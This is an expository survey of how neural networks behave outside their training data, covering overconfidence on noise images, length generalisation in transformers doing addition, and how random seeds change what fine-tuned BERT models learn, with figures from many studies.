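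The proof multiplies every number in an input by a factor α. For large α, the score of each class changes along a straight line, because a ReLU network is linear along such a path far from its data. The lines have different slopes unless two classes have identical weights there, which is very unlikely after normal training. A classifier's probabilities depend on the differences between its scores, and these differences grow with α. For two classes whose scores differ by 0.1α, the confidence is 52% at α = 1, 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100.

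The unit that computes 2a + 0.1b + 0.5 shows how both results can hold. The unfamiliar features a = 0 and b = 1 give 0.6, which is mostly bias. Multiplying them by 1,000 gives 100.5, only 0.5 of which is bias. Kang and colleagues changed what an image shows while keeping its pixel values in their usual range, whereas Hein and colleagues let the values grow without limit. The networks in the proof by Kang and colleagues have no biases before the last layer, so multiplying the input by ten multiplies everything except the final bias by ten. Large enough inputs would therefore produce large outputs even in these networks, which is why their setup limits the size of the inputs.

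Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel brightness only runs from 0 to 1. They measured confidence on smoothed noise within that range, then looked for the factor by which they would have to multiply unsmoothed noise for confidence to reach 99.9%.

| Training images | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Median factor for 99.9% |
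|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 |

All four networks were less confident on noise than on test images, as expected if their outputs return to the constant. But the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise was still 82.5%, far above the constant of 10%. Confidence also did not fall steadily as images became less like the training images. The CIFAR-10 network was less confident on photographs from CIFAR-100, at 76.4%, than on noise, which resembles its training images much less.

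Images within the usual range can also produce very high confidence. Hein and colleagues reduced every value above 1 in the scaled-up noise images to 1. With a scaling factor of 8.1, this sets about 88% of the values to full brightness and leaves the rest darker. The networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images. The difference between scaling an image and changing its content therefore explains only part of the disagreement. The rest may come from how the images were chosen, because the experimenters had searched for scaling factors that made the network confident. With a wider search, in which each pixel of a noise image could change by up to 0.3, average confidence reached 100% for all four networks.

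Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise, including the altered noise images on which the network was most confident. On CIFAR-10, this reduced confidence on the altered noise from 100% to 11% without increasing error on test images. Confidence on photographs of house numbers also fell, from 80.0% to 26.3%. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like the training images, confidence was still 76.4%, and multiplying noise by a median factor of 45 still produced 99.9% confidence.

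By contrast, a classifier built from squared-exponential kernels provably returns to equal class probabilities far enough from its training images, for the same reason a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean.

### Larger and pretrained models

Later work on pretrained models gives only indirect evidence about whether outputs return to a constant, and no published study seems to have repeated the 2023 test with large pretrained image models.

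The closest follow-up, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), studies language models. The researchers *fine-tuned* the language model Llama 2 7B, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model had done badly on it before fine-tuning. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar training questions and C for the other half. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions approached the same even split. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over all four letters, so were the predictions.

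The constant here comes from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, not the whole training set. A trivia experiment supports this. Labelling the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions "I don't know" taught the model to give that answer mainly to unfamiliar questions. Assigning the same number of these labels at random made it give that answer equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Changing the rewards could also change the model's default response to unfamiliar questions. With a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, a blind guess among four letters gets −1.75 on average. The model guessed when the reward for abstaining was −3, and abstained when it was 0.

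These experiments are weaker evidence about extrapolation than the image experiments. The new questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, so the model had already been trained on unfamiliar questions of the same kind. The CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, were trained without any damaged photographs.

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) casts some doubt on the mechanism for images. In the pretrained models it examined, which include vision transformers, photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes tended to have larger features than ImageNet photographs. The mechanism requires the signal to be weaker after the next layer's weights are applied. Larger features make this less likely but do not rule it out. Results from one type of network also may not carry over to others. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) supports earlier evidence that many methods for detecting unfamiliar images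 are tuned to the features of convolutional networks such as ResNet.

Predictions can also return to a constant for another reason. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies pretrained models for tables of data, which receive the training examples together with each query and combine them in a weighted average. Queries so far from the training examples that all the examples get nearly equal weight receive the same prediction. This constant need not be the optimal one, and a query outside the training range may not be far enough away for the argument to apply. Just outside the training range on a sine wave, TabPFN, a model of this type, did worse than the optimal constant of 0.

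## Transformers trained on short sums and tested on long ones

For sums, the training range can be defined by length, whereas for photographs it depends on how one measures distance. If no number in the training examples has more than 40 digits, a sum of two 100-digit numbers is outside the range. *Length generalisation* is success on inputs longer than any in training. Researchers study it mainly in *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most language models, and often use addition because a computer can check every answer.

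### Position codes

A transformer processes text as a sequence of *tokens*. In these experiments most tokens are single characters, so "57+68=" is six tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and revises the lists layer by layer. In each layer, a step called *attention* updates each token's list by adding a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, with weights that depend on how well the lists match. The network produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

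Matching by content alone does not distinguish one 6 in a sum from another, so most transformers also use *position codes*. In the simplest version, the network learns a list of numbers for each position and adds it to the embedding of the token there. If every training example is shorter than 60 tokens, no example affects the code for position 60, just as no example affects a ReLU unit that is zero at all the training inputs. On a longer sum, the later layers then receive numbers they have not learned to use.

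Other codes, such as FIRE, depend on the distance between two tokens. FIRE passes a ratio through a small network. For a token at position i and an earlier one d places back, the ratio is log(cd + 1)/log(ci + 1), where c is a learned constant (for small i, a learned minimum replaces i). Since d is never larger than i, the ratio stays between 0 and 1 at any length. As with the sine and cosine features, longer inputs therefore produce values in a range familiar from training, although the ratios for neighbouring tokens get closer together as the input grows. Some transformers have no position codes but still pick up some information about order, because each token receives no information from later ones.

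### One sum in two orders

The sum 4567 + 5432 is 9999, and 4567 + 5433 is 10000. Changing the last digit of the second number changes every digit of the answer. A transformer that writes the answer in the normal order must write the first digit before the others, so it has to work out the carries through all four columns at once. In a 100-digit sum it may have to do this through 100 columns.

With all the digits reversed, the second sum becomes 7654 + 3345 = 00001, and the network can work as children do at school:

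| Column | Digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | none | 1 | 1 | none |

The network doesn't have to store the carry. A column produces a carry exactly when the digit written for it is smaller than the sum of its two digits. In column 2 the digits add up to 9 and the written digit is 0, so there is a carry.

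Two digits and a carry can combine in only 200 ways, and short sums contain all of them. A 100-digit sum repeats the same cases, so the arithmetic itself needs no extrapolation. The network still has to find the right two digits to add. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) regard this as the main difficulty. When they trained networks on sums of up to 10 digits and tested them on 11, a common mistake was to add neighboring digits instead of the correct ones.

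The normal order also allows a misleading shortcut. An incoming carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens in one random column in ten. A rule that uses only the three columns to the right of each digit therefore has too little information for about one digit in a thousand. Random training sums hardly distinguish this rule from correct addition, but it fails on sums with long chains of carries.

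### Failure at familiar positions

Transformers can also fail on longer inputs for reasons other than untrained position codes. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models on *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones. The models had 244 million to 64 billion parameters and were pretrained on ordinary text. They were fine-tuned on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested on strings of up to 40. At every model size, accuracy was nearly perfect at the training lengths and poor on longer strings. The same models failed similarly on short computer programs when trained on lengths of 3 to 8 and tested on lengths up to 19.

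In another experiment every string had 30 bits, and only the number of ones varied, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in testing. The network had therefore seen every position in training. Accuracy was still 100% inside the training range and no better than guessing outside it. Anil and colleagues infer that the network counts all the ones at once and then converts the count into an answer. If so, learning the answer for 14 ones does not help it with 24. Keeping a running record of odd or even would also have fit the training strings, and would have worked outside the training range.

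### Short programs in a transformer's own operations

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers can still do when inputs are longer than those in training. They wrote solutions to tasks in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. A program can apply one operation to every token, or select earlier tokens by a comparison and take their average, minimum or maximum. It has no loops, and although it can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, it cannot do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

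"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program describes the solution, and the training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere. The paper treats training as a search for the shortest program that fits the examples, though it doesn't claim that the trained weights contain that program.

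Small transformers trained from scratch on counting sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly up to 150, the longest length tested. Networks that had copied strings of up to 40 distinct symbols could copy strings of 50. A short program can do this task by finding the current symbol in the original string and writing the one after it. That program doesn't work when there are only two symbols, because they repeat constantly, and the networks failed on longer strings of this kind. On parity and ordinary addition, the networks did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

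The researchers then changed the format of the sums to allow a shorter program. They put a letter before each digit, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7, and reversed the answer to b1a9. The network could now find the digits in each column by matching letters. When the training sums had more than 40 digits, most of 20 runs gave perfect results on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries. With the letters but without the reversal, no run succeeded on those sums until the training data included carry chains of every length. The format performed a step that the network could not learn to extend, as the built-in minimum did for the graph networks.

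Whether a program is short depends on the language it is written in, as Goodman's argument about "grue" suggests. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues designed RASP-L to exclude operations they expected to be hard for transformers to learn, so some of its agreement with the results is by design. The experiments with new formats are better evidence for the conjecture, because it indicated which changes should help.

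### Same training, different seeds

Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined reversed digits and letter-like hints with FIRE codes and *randomised positions*. This last technique numbers the tokens of a short example with increasing numbers from a much wider range, such as 3, 17 and 41, so that training also covers large position numbers. The table shows how long a sum their standard network, with 25 million parameters, could handle after training on sums of different lengths.

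| Longest training sums | Longest sums it could extend to | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |

The last row may understate how long a sum the network can handle, since the tests stopped at 100 digits. But the hints came from an ordered list of 102 symbols and started at random places in that list during training, so the network had already seen every symbol it would need for 100 digits. Slightly longer numbers would have used up the list.

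The accuracy of more than 98% at 100 digits comes from the best of ten runs that differed only in the *random seed* for the starting weights. All ten had almost no training loss and were perfect on sums within the training range, but their accuracy on longer sums ranged from nearly perfect to very poor. Changing the order of the examples also greatly affected accuracy on long sums, which rose and fell even during a single training run. A larger network did not help. One with 268 million parameters was less accurate at 100 digits than one with 5 million, which reached 80%.

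Part of this spread comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as wrong if any digit is wrong. If digit errors are independent, 99.98% accuracy per digit gives 98% of 100-digit answers right, while 99% per digit gives 37%. In most runs, over 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. But all ten runs passed tests within the training range, so no such test could have identified the good ones. Language models fine-tuned to understand sentences also differ between seeds.

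### Abacus embeddings

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) replaced the letters with a position code that restarts at each number. In 7654 + 3345, the digits 7 and 3 both get code 1, the digits 6 and 3 both get code 2, and so on. These *Abacus embeddings* mark which digits belong in the same column without making the text longer.

Training on sums of up to 20 digits would normally leave code 50 untrained. McLeish and colleagues therefore started numbering the digits in each training example at a random point from 1 to 100, so that a four-digit number might get codes 58 to 61. At test time the numbering always began at 1. With this method, networks trained on up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on sums of 100 digits. A standard network averaged 92.9% accuracy across all the tests beyond 20 digits and up to 100. Reusing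 the same layers several times and feeding the input back in at each layer raised this to 99.1%. These figures are averages over three runs, which the researchers describe as fairly consistent.

Adding two 20-digit numbers can give a 21-digit answer, so training with random starting points covers codes up to 120. McLeish and colleagues report success up to 120 digits and acknowledge that the codes can't work beyond the positions covered in training. The network extrapolates to longer numbers using only codes it saw in training, so someone had to decide in advance how long the test sums could be.

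In sorting, Abacus embeddings help with longer numbers but not with longer lists. After training on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, a network with these embeddings sorted 69% of lists correctly when the numbers had up to 30 digits, compared with 55% for a network with FIRE. When the lists had up to 30 numbers instead, it sorted only 10% correctly, compared with 21% for FIRE.

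### How long the training examples have to be

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) turned the conjecture about short programs into a theorem, using a language called C-RASP. C-RASP programs count how many tokens so far meet a condition and compare the counts. For example, a program can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by checking whether the count of a's minus the count of b's is above zero. The theorem guarantees length generalisation for every task that has a C-RASP program. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) summarises experiments in which transformers generalised on the tasks that a version of C-RASP with positions can express and failed on the others.

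The guarantee applies to an idealised learner, which *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes as a sequence of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that eventually settle on one algorithm. The theorem doesn't specify the length at which this happens.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no general formula for this length can exist. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the size of two C-RASP programs, a length N such that if the programs agree on every string up to length N, they agree on all strings. Running both programs on every string up to that length would then show whether they are equivalent. But for any polynomial equation, there is a C-RASP program with two nested levels of counting that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution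 in whole numbers. Checking whether this program is equivalent to one that accepts nothing would show whether the equation has a solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all polynomial equations.

The result depends on unlimited precision, but real computers round their numbers. For transformers with fixed precision, Yang and colleagues proved that training strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program are enough. In the worst case, the learner needs at least one string that long.

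Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, examine an apparent counterexample. Parity has no C-RASP program, but for every k there is a program for parity on strings with at most k ones. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will succeed on these strings, yet they fail even when k is only 50. Zetzsche and colleagues prove that exponentially many examples in k are enough to learn this task, while polynomially many are enough to learn whether a string has more than k ones. Transformers also did much better on the second task in their experiments. However, the proofs give only upper bounds, so they don't show that the parity task requires exponentially many examples.

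Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) describe a trade-off between the number of training examples and their length in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. For fixed-precision transformers without position codes, they calculate a length C such that any two networks that agree on every string of up to C symbols agree on all strings. If a learner perfectly fits N random training strings of up to K symbols, its error rate on longer strings is at most a constant divided by N·a. Here a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a 1/s chance of success, and s is the number of different symbols.

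With two symbols and C = 20, a is about one in a million at K = 20 and 0.56 at K = 40, so doubling the length of the strings reduces the number of examples required by a factor of about 590,000. Lengthening them further helps little. For strings shorter than C, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many examples there are. The calculated C can be far larger than 20 for a realistic network, and the proof replaces gradient descent with an idealised learner. But Henry and colleagues also found in experiments that, with a fixed number of training tokens, longer strings could work better than more strings.

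### Training on a network's own answers

A network might be able to produce longer training examples itself. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, tried this with a 14-million-parameter transformer without position codes. They first trained it on two million reversed sums of up to 16 digits, with correct answers. They then gave it 50,000 sums of 17 digits, added its answers to the training data without checking them, and trained it further. The next round used 18 digits. The network was still almost perfectly accurate when the sums reached 100 digits.

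With sums in the normal order, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. Wrong answers entered the training data and led to more wrong answers in the next round, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". Many wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest in their batch. With this filter, the network started from 10 digits and stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits. For multiplication, they trained five networks with different seeds and kept only answers on which at least four agreed. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, single networks averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers kept were right. Disagreement between seeds outside the training range helps here, because the vote removes mistakes that only one or two networks make.

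Whether this is extrapolation depends on what counts as the learner. The final network has trained on 99-digit sums, so a 100-digit sum is at most one digit beyond its training range. The whole procedure, however, received correct answers only for sums of up to 16 digits and produced a function that works at 100 digits. It extrapolated in more than eighty small steps, each of which extended the training range for the next.

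The steps add no information about the correct answers. If a network's bias leads it to a wrong continuation, training on its own output reinforces the error. A tanh network fitted to one cycle of the sine and then trained on its own predictions would learn to level off. Lee and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they trained a network on its own wrong answers to sums and retested it on the same sums. Its accuracy on them fell further with each round. Voting can't detect a mistake that all the networks share. Their method also requires the network to be mostly right already one step beyond its examples, which is not the case for multiplication without intermediate steps.

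Training on related tasks can also extend the range of lengths a transformer handles. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) describes transformers trained on full addition only up to 16 digits, but on two simpler tasks, addition without carries and finding the carries, up to 32 digits. These transformers could sometimes do full addition with 17 to 32 digits, though results varied widely between five seeds. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, where no task had training examples.

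### Large language models

The small networks of Lee and colleagues and of Zhou, Alon and colleagues learned little besides the task they were tested on. They had to answer sums directly, although the networks that learned multiplication wrote out intermediate steps first. A large language model is trained on so much text that its users seldom know the longest sum in its training data. It can also write out intermediate steps or call a calculator, so its accuracy on long sums is hard to interpret without knowing which method it used.

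Written steps, like reversed digits, help because each step has the same form at any length. Anil and colleagues showed a 128-billion-parameter model a few short worked examples of parity, phrased as people flipping a coin. The model then answered problems with 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. Fine-tuning on written solutions, without worked examples in the prompt, did not produce this ability. After fine-tuning with such examples in the prompt, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the solution. At an error rate of 1% per step, 82% of 20-step solutions would have no mistakes, but only 37% of 100-step solutions would. These experiments date from 2022, and much more capable models have since replaced those used.

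When a model uses a calculator, a program that handles numbers of any length does the addition, and the model only has to copy the digits in and the result out. The small transformers that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained could not copy strings with repeated symbols when the strings were longer than those in training. But copying a 100-digit number is more likely to fall inside the training range of a large model that has learned from long documents.

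## One language model fine-tuned a hundred times

In the addition experiments, networks with different random seeds all learned the short sums, but only some could do long ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found similar variation in a network trained on ordinary English. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on the same examples. Every copy began with the same pretrained weights. The seed changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

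### Two rules for the same examples

The task was *natural language inference*. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the model decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The examples came from MNLI, a collection with about 393,000 training pairs. In one pair, the hypothesis "She turned to him" follows from the premise "Finally she turned back to him".

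A learner could get this right by working out who did what to whom. It could also use a cruder rule and answer that the hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise. The two rules give different answers when the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor". The cruder rule wrongly gives the answer that the hypothesis follows, because both sentences contain the same words.

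McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A learner can handle these with a second shortcut that treats all such pairs as contradictions. That leaves 128 examples, or 0.03% of the training set. Unlike the rival rules for the four points, the overlap rule does not fit the data perfectly, but ignoring the exceptions adds almost nothing to the training loss.

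The same researchers built a test set called HANS to separate the rules. It has 30 types of sentence pair with 1,000 examples each. In half of the types, the overlap rule or a narrower version of it gives the wrong answer. A model only has to decide whether the hypothesis follows, so guessing would score 50%.

### The hundred runs

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's own test examples, but between 0% and 66.2% on the HANS sentences with subject and object swapped. The table gives the results for the five types in which the overlap rule is wrong and the narrower versions don't apply.

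| Type | Premise and hypothesis | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
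| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Chance in the choice of test sentences cannot explain this spread. With 1,000 sentences, it would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point, but the standard deviation between runs on swapped sentences was 17 points. Chance could, however, explain much of the small differences on ordinary tests. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT on a different task, where the measured error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, and estimates that this would have been only 0.21 on an unlimited test set.

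Every run scored at least 93% on average where the overlap rule gives the right answer, so the better runs were not just rejecting more hypotheses. But no run had fully learned the syntactic rule, since even the best score on swapped sentences was only modestly above guessing.

The runs still seem to form two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an analysis by Juneja and colleagues that groups the runs by whether the loss stays low on a path from one run's weights to another's. These groups are almost the same as those formed by dividing the runs by their HANS scores. The loss rises between the two groups, so a run that has settled in one is unlikely to move to the other with further training.

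### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020; journal version 2022). This is underdetermination applied to the whole procedure, including the final test on held-out data.

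Underspecification differs from a fault in the data that affects every run. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious moles in the photographs used to train one skin cancer classifier. The marks predicted cancer in those photographs, so the most accurate classifier would use them whatever its random seed. When a training procedure is underspecified, some runs may have the fault and others may not.

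One of their cases is a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times with different seeds on images from four types of camera, then tested each version on a fifth type. Accuracy varied more between runs on the new camera than on the ordinary test. The new camera had fewer test images (287 versus 3,712), but that alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Two of the networks gave equally reliable probabilities of disease for the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed on the new one.

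The effect was larger for damaged photographs. Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies' scores on ordinary images had no clear relationship with their scores on damaged ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped with damaged images.

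D'Amour and colleagues also extended the BERT experiment by pretraining a larger BERT five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, and the rank correlation between their MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07. The pretraining seed, which McCoy, Min and Linzen had held fixed, also affected the HANS scores.

### What the seed can decide

The seed had much less effect on passive sentences. Accuracy on swapped sentences varied by 66 points across seeds, but every run got at least 96% of passives wrong. The seed can only affect which rule a run learns among those that the architecture, pretraining and data make easy to learn.

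In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. Each training string satisfied both of two rules or neither. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires them to nest properly. The string "())(" has equal numbers but isn't nested, and the researchers kept such strings for testing. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on strings that satisfied both rules or neither.

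Networks with two or three layers learned either counting or nesting, depending on the seed and the training settings. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. Without weight decay, which penalises large weights, some one-layer networks judged the test strings, but not ordinary ones, by the first bracket alone. If someone had trained only one-layer networks with weight decay, all of them would have counted brackets, and their agreement would have been no evidence that counting was the intended rule.

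Larger networks can apply a rule more consistently, but it is not always the right rule. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The examples fitted both the English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. In one setting, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences that separate the rules. With six layers, most of the 80 seeds scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

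### A preference for simple rules

BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, even though it failed on swapped sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen point out that the same pretrained model does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. The overlap rule was simpler than a rule that used the distinction, and it worked nearly as well on the training data.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this preference with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Either half alone determined the label. The networks used only the digit, so they failed when the experimenters randomised the digits, even though the photographs still contained the answer. The simple rule was wrong for anyone who wanted a vehicle classifier. In another test, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which fully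 determined the label. Randomising the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but randomising all 249 complex ones did not lower it.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. If a linear rule separates the classes, the network relies mainly on that rule, however many complex features are available. But there is no single ranking of rules by simplicity. In the bracket experiment, weight decay favoured nesting in networks with two layers and counting in networks with one or three.

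*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the list of cases it gets wrong. Suppose the syntactic rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the overlap rule, and each exception takes 5 bits. The 128 exceptions in MNLI then take 640 bits, so the overlap rule gives the shorter total. With ten times as much data of the same kind, the exceptions would take 6,400 bits, and the syntactic rule would give the shorter total. Without exceptions, no amount of data would favour the syntactic rule. Marty and colleagues add that more data can also do harm by making a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

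More varied data can also make a shortcut harder to learn. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), some models learned from sequences in which each token always played the same role, so memorising the roles worked as well as learning the general rule. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, these models failed when the test reversed the roles. They passed when the vocabulary was larger and there were more roles to memorise. Adding the missing cases directly also helps. BERT made fewer mistakes on HANS when McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added similar sentences to its training data.

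### Newer models

Researchers rarely compare seeds in large models because fine-tuning them is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes. Most of the evidence comes from small models or partial retraining. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and reports that training was highly consistent apart from a few outliers.

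Models with similar pretraining losses can generalize differently after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models' final losses were within 5% of each other. They were then fine-tuned to calculate angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%, and only two of these were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss.

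The difference came from how the models represented the cities internally. Training two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation raised their accuracy on mixed questions to 27% and 28%. Training them to copy its outputs on the pretraining text did not change their accuracy, although their outputs became more alike. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, much as supplying sine and cosine features helped with the sine wave.

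Zhao and colleagues tried a substitute for repeated pretraining that takes less compute. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, and trained each model 80 times with different seeds on news text mixed with some multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data was multiple-choice, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one that almost never gave a valid answer and one that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above 25% with every seed, so in this case the larger model was less sensitive to the seed.

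### Disagreement between runs as a warning

If runs give different answers, at most one answer can be right, so disagreement is a sign of error. The BERT runs show that this sign can be useful inside the training range. Of MNLI's 9,815 test examples, all 100 runs were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526, an error rate of 7% across these two groups. On the remaining 2,763, where only some runs were right, the average run was wrong nearly 40% of the time.

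Results on other tasks are less encouraging. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, two runs gave the same answer to 94.8% of questions on average. Both were right on 82.4%, so they gave the same wrong answer to 12.4%. A single run was wrong on 15.0%, so comparing it with a second run would have missed more than four-fifths of its errors. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, the same comparison would have missed about two-fifths.

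Outside the training range, copies of a model often disagree more, but their agreement also becomes less reliable. D'Amour and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two copies disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images, a sign that the data had changed. But two copies agreed on 49% of ObjectNet images and each was right on only 26%, so at least 47% of the answers they agreed on were wrong, compared with between 10% and 19% on ImageNet.

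The passives in HANS are a more extreme case, since the BERT runs nearly always gave the same wrong answer. A shared inductive bias can produce the same result in simpler learners. For example, the ReLU networks fitted closely to x² all continue along nearly the same wrong line.

Comparing variants of a single model has given mixed results. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) adds noise to a language model's internal reasoning and compares the resulting answers. The error rate was typically 40% to 70% when few answers agreed, and generally below 15% when all did. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares copies of a small model stored with different numerical precision. In pairs of one wrong and one right answer, disagreement between the copies identified the wrong one 68.4% of the time. The model's own uncertainty did so 68.2% of the time, so the second copy added almost nothing.

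Even models from different developers share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

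Morwani and colleagues propose training each new network on features that the earlier ones did not use, so that the models differ. Combining such networks made predictions more robust to random noise in the inputs. On MNLI, a second network that could not use word overlap might disagree with the first about the doctor and the lawyer, whereas two ordinary runs could both be wrong.

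## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

Researchers can write longer sums or trickier sentences when they need them, but they can't create stronger storms to observe. Detailed global weather data cover only a few decades, and the next severe storm may be stronger than any in them.

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes in the state of the atmosphere, such as the wind, pressure and temperature at points across the globe, and predicts the state a few hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to ten days or more. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Physics-based forecasting instead solves equations for the motion of the air that do not depend on whether a similar storm has occurred before.

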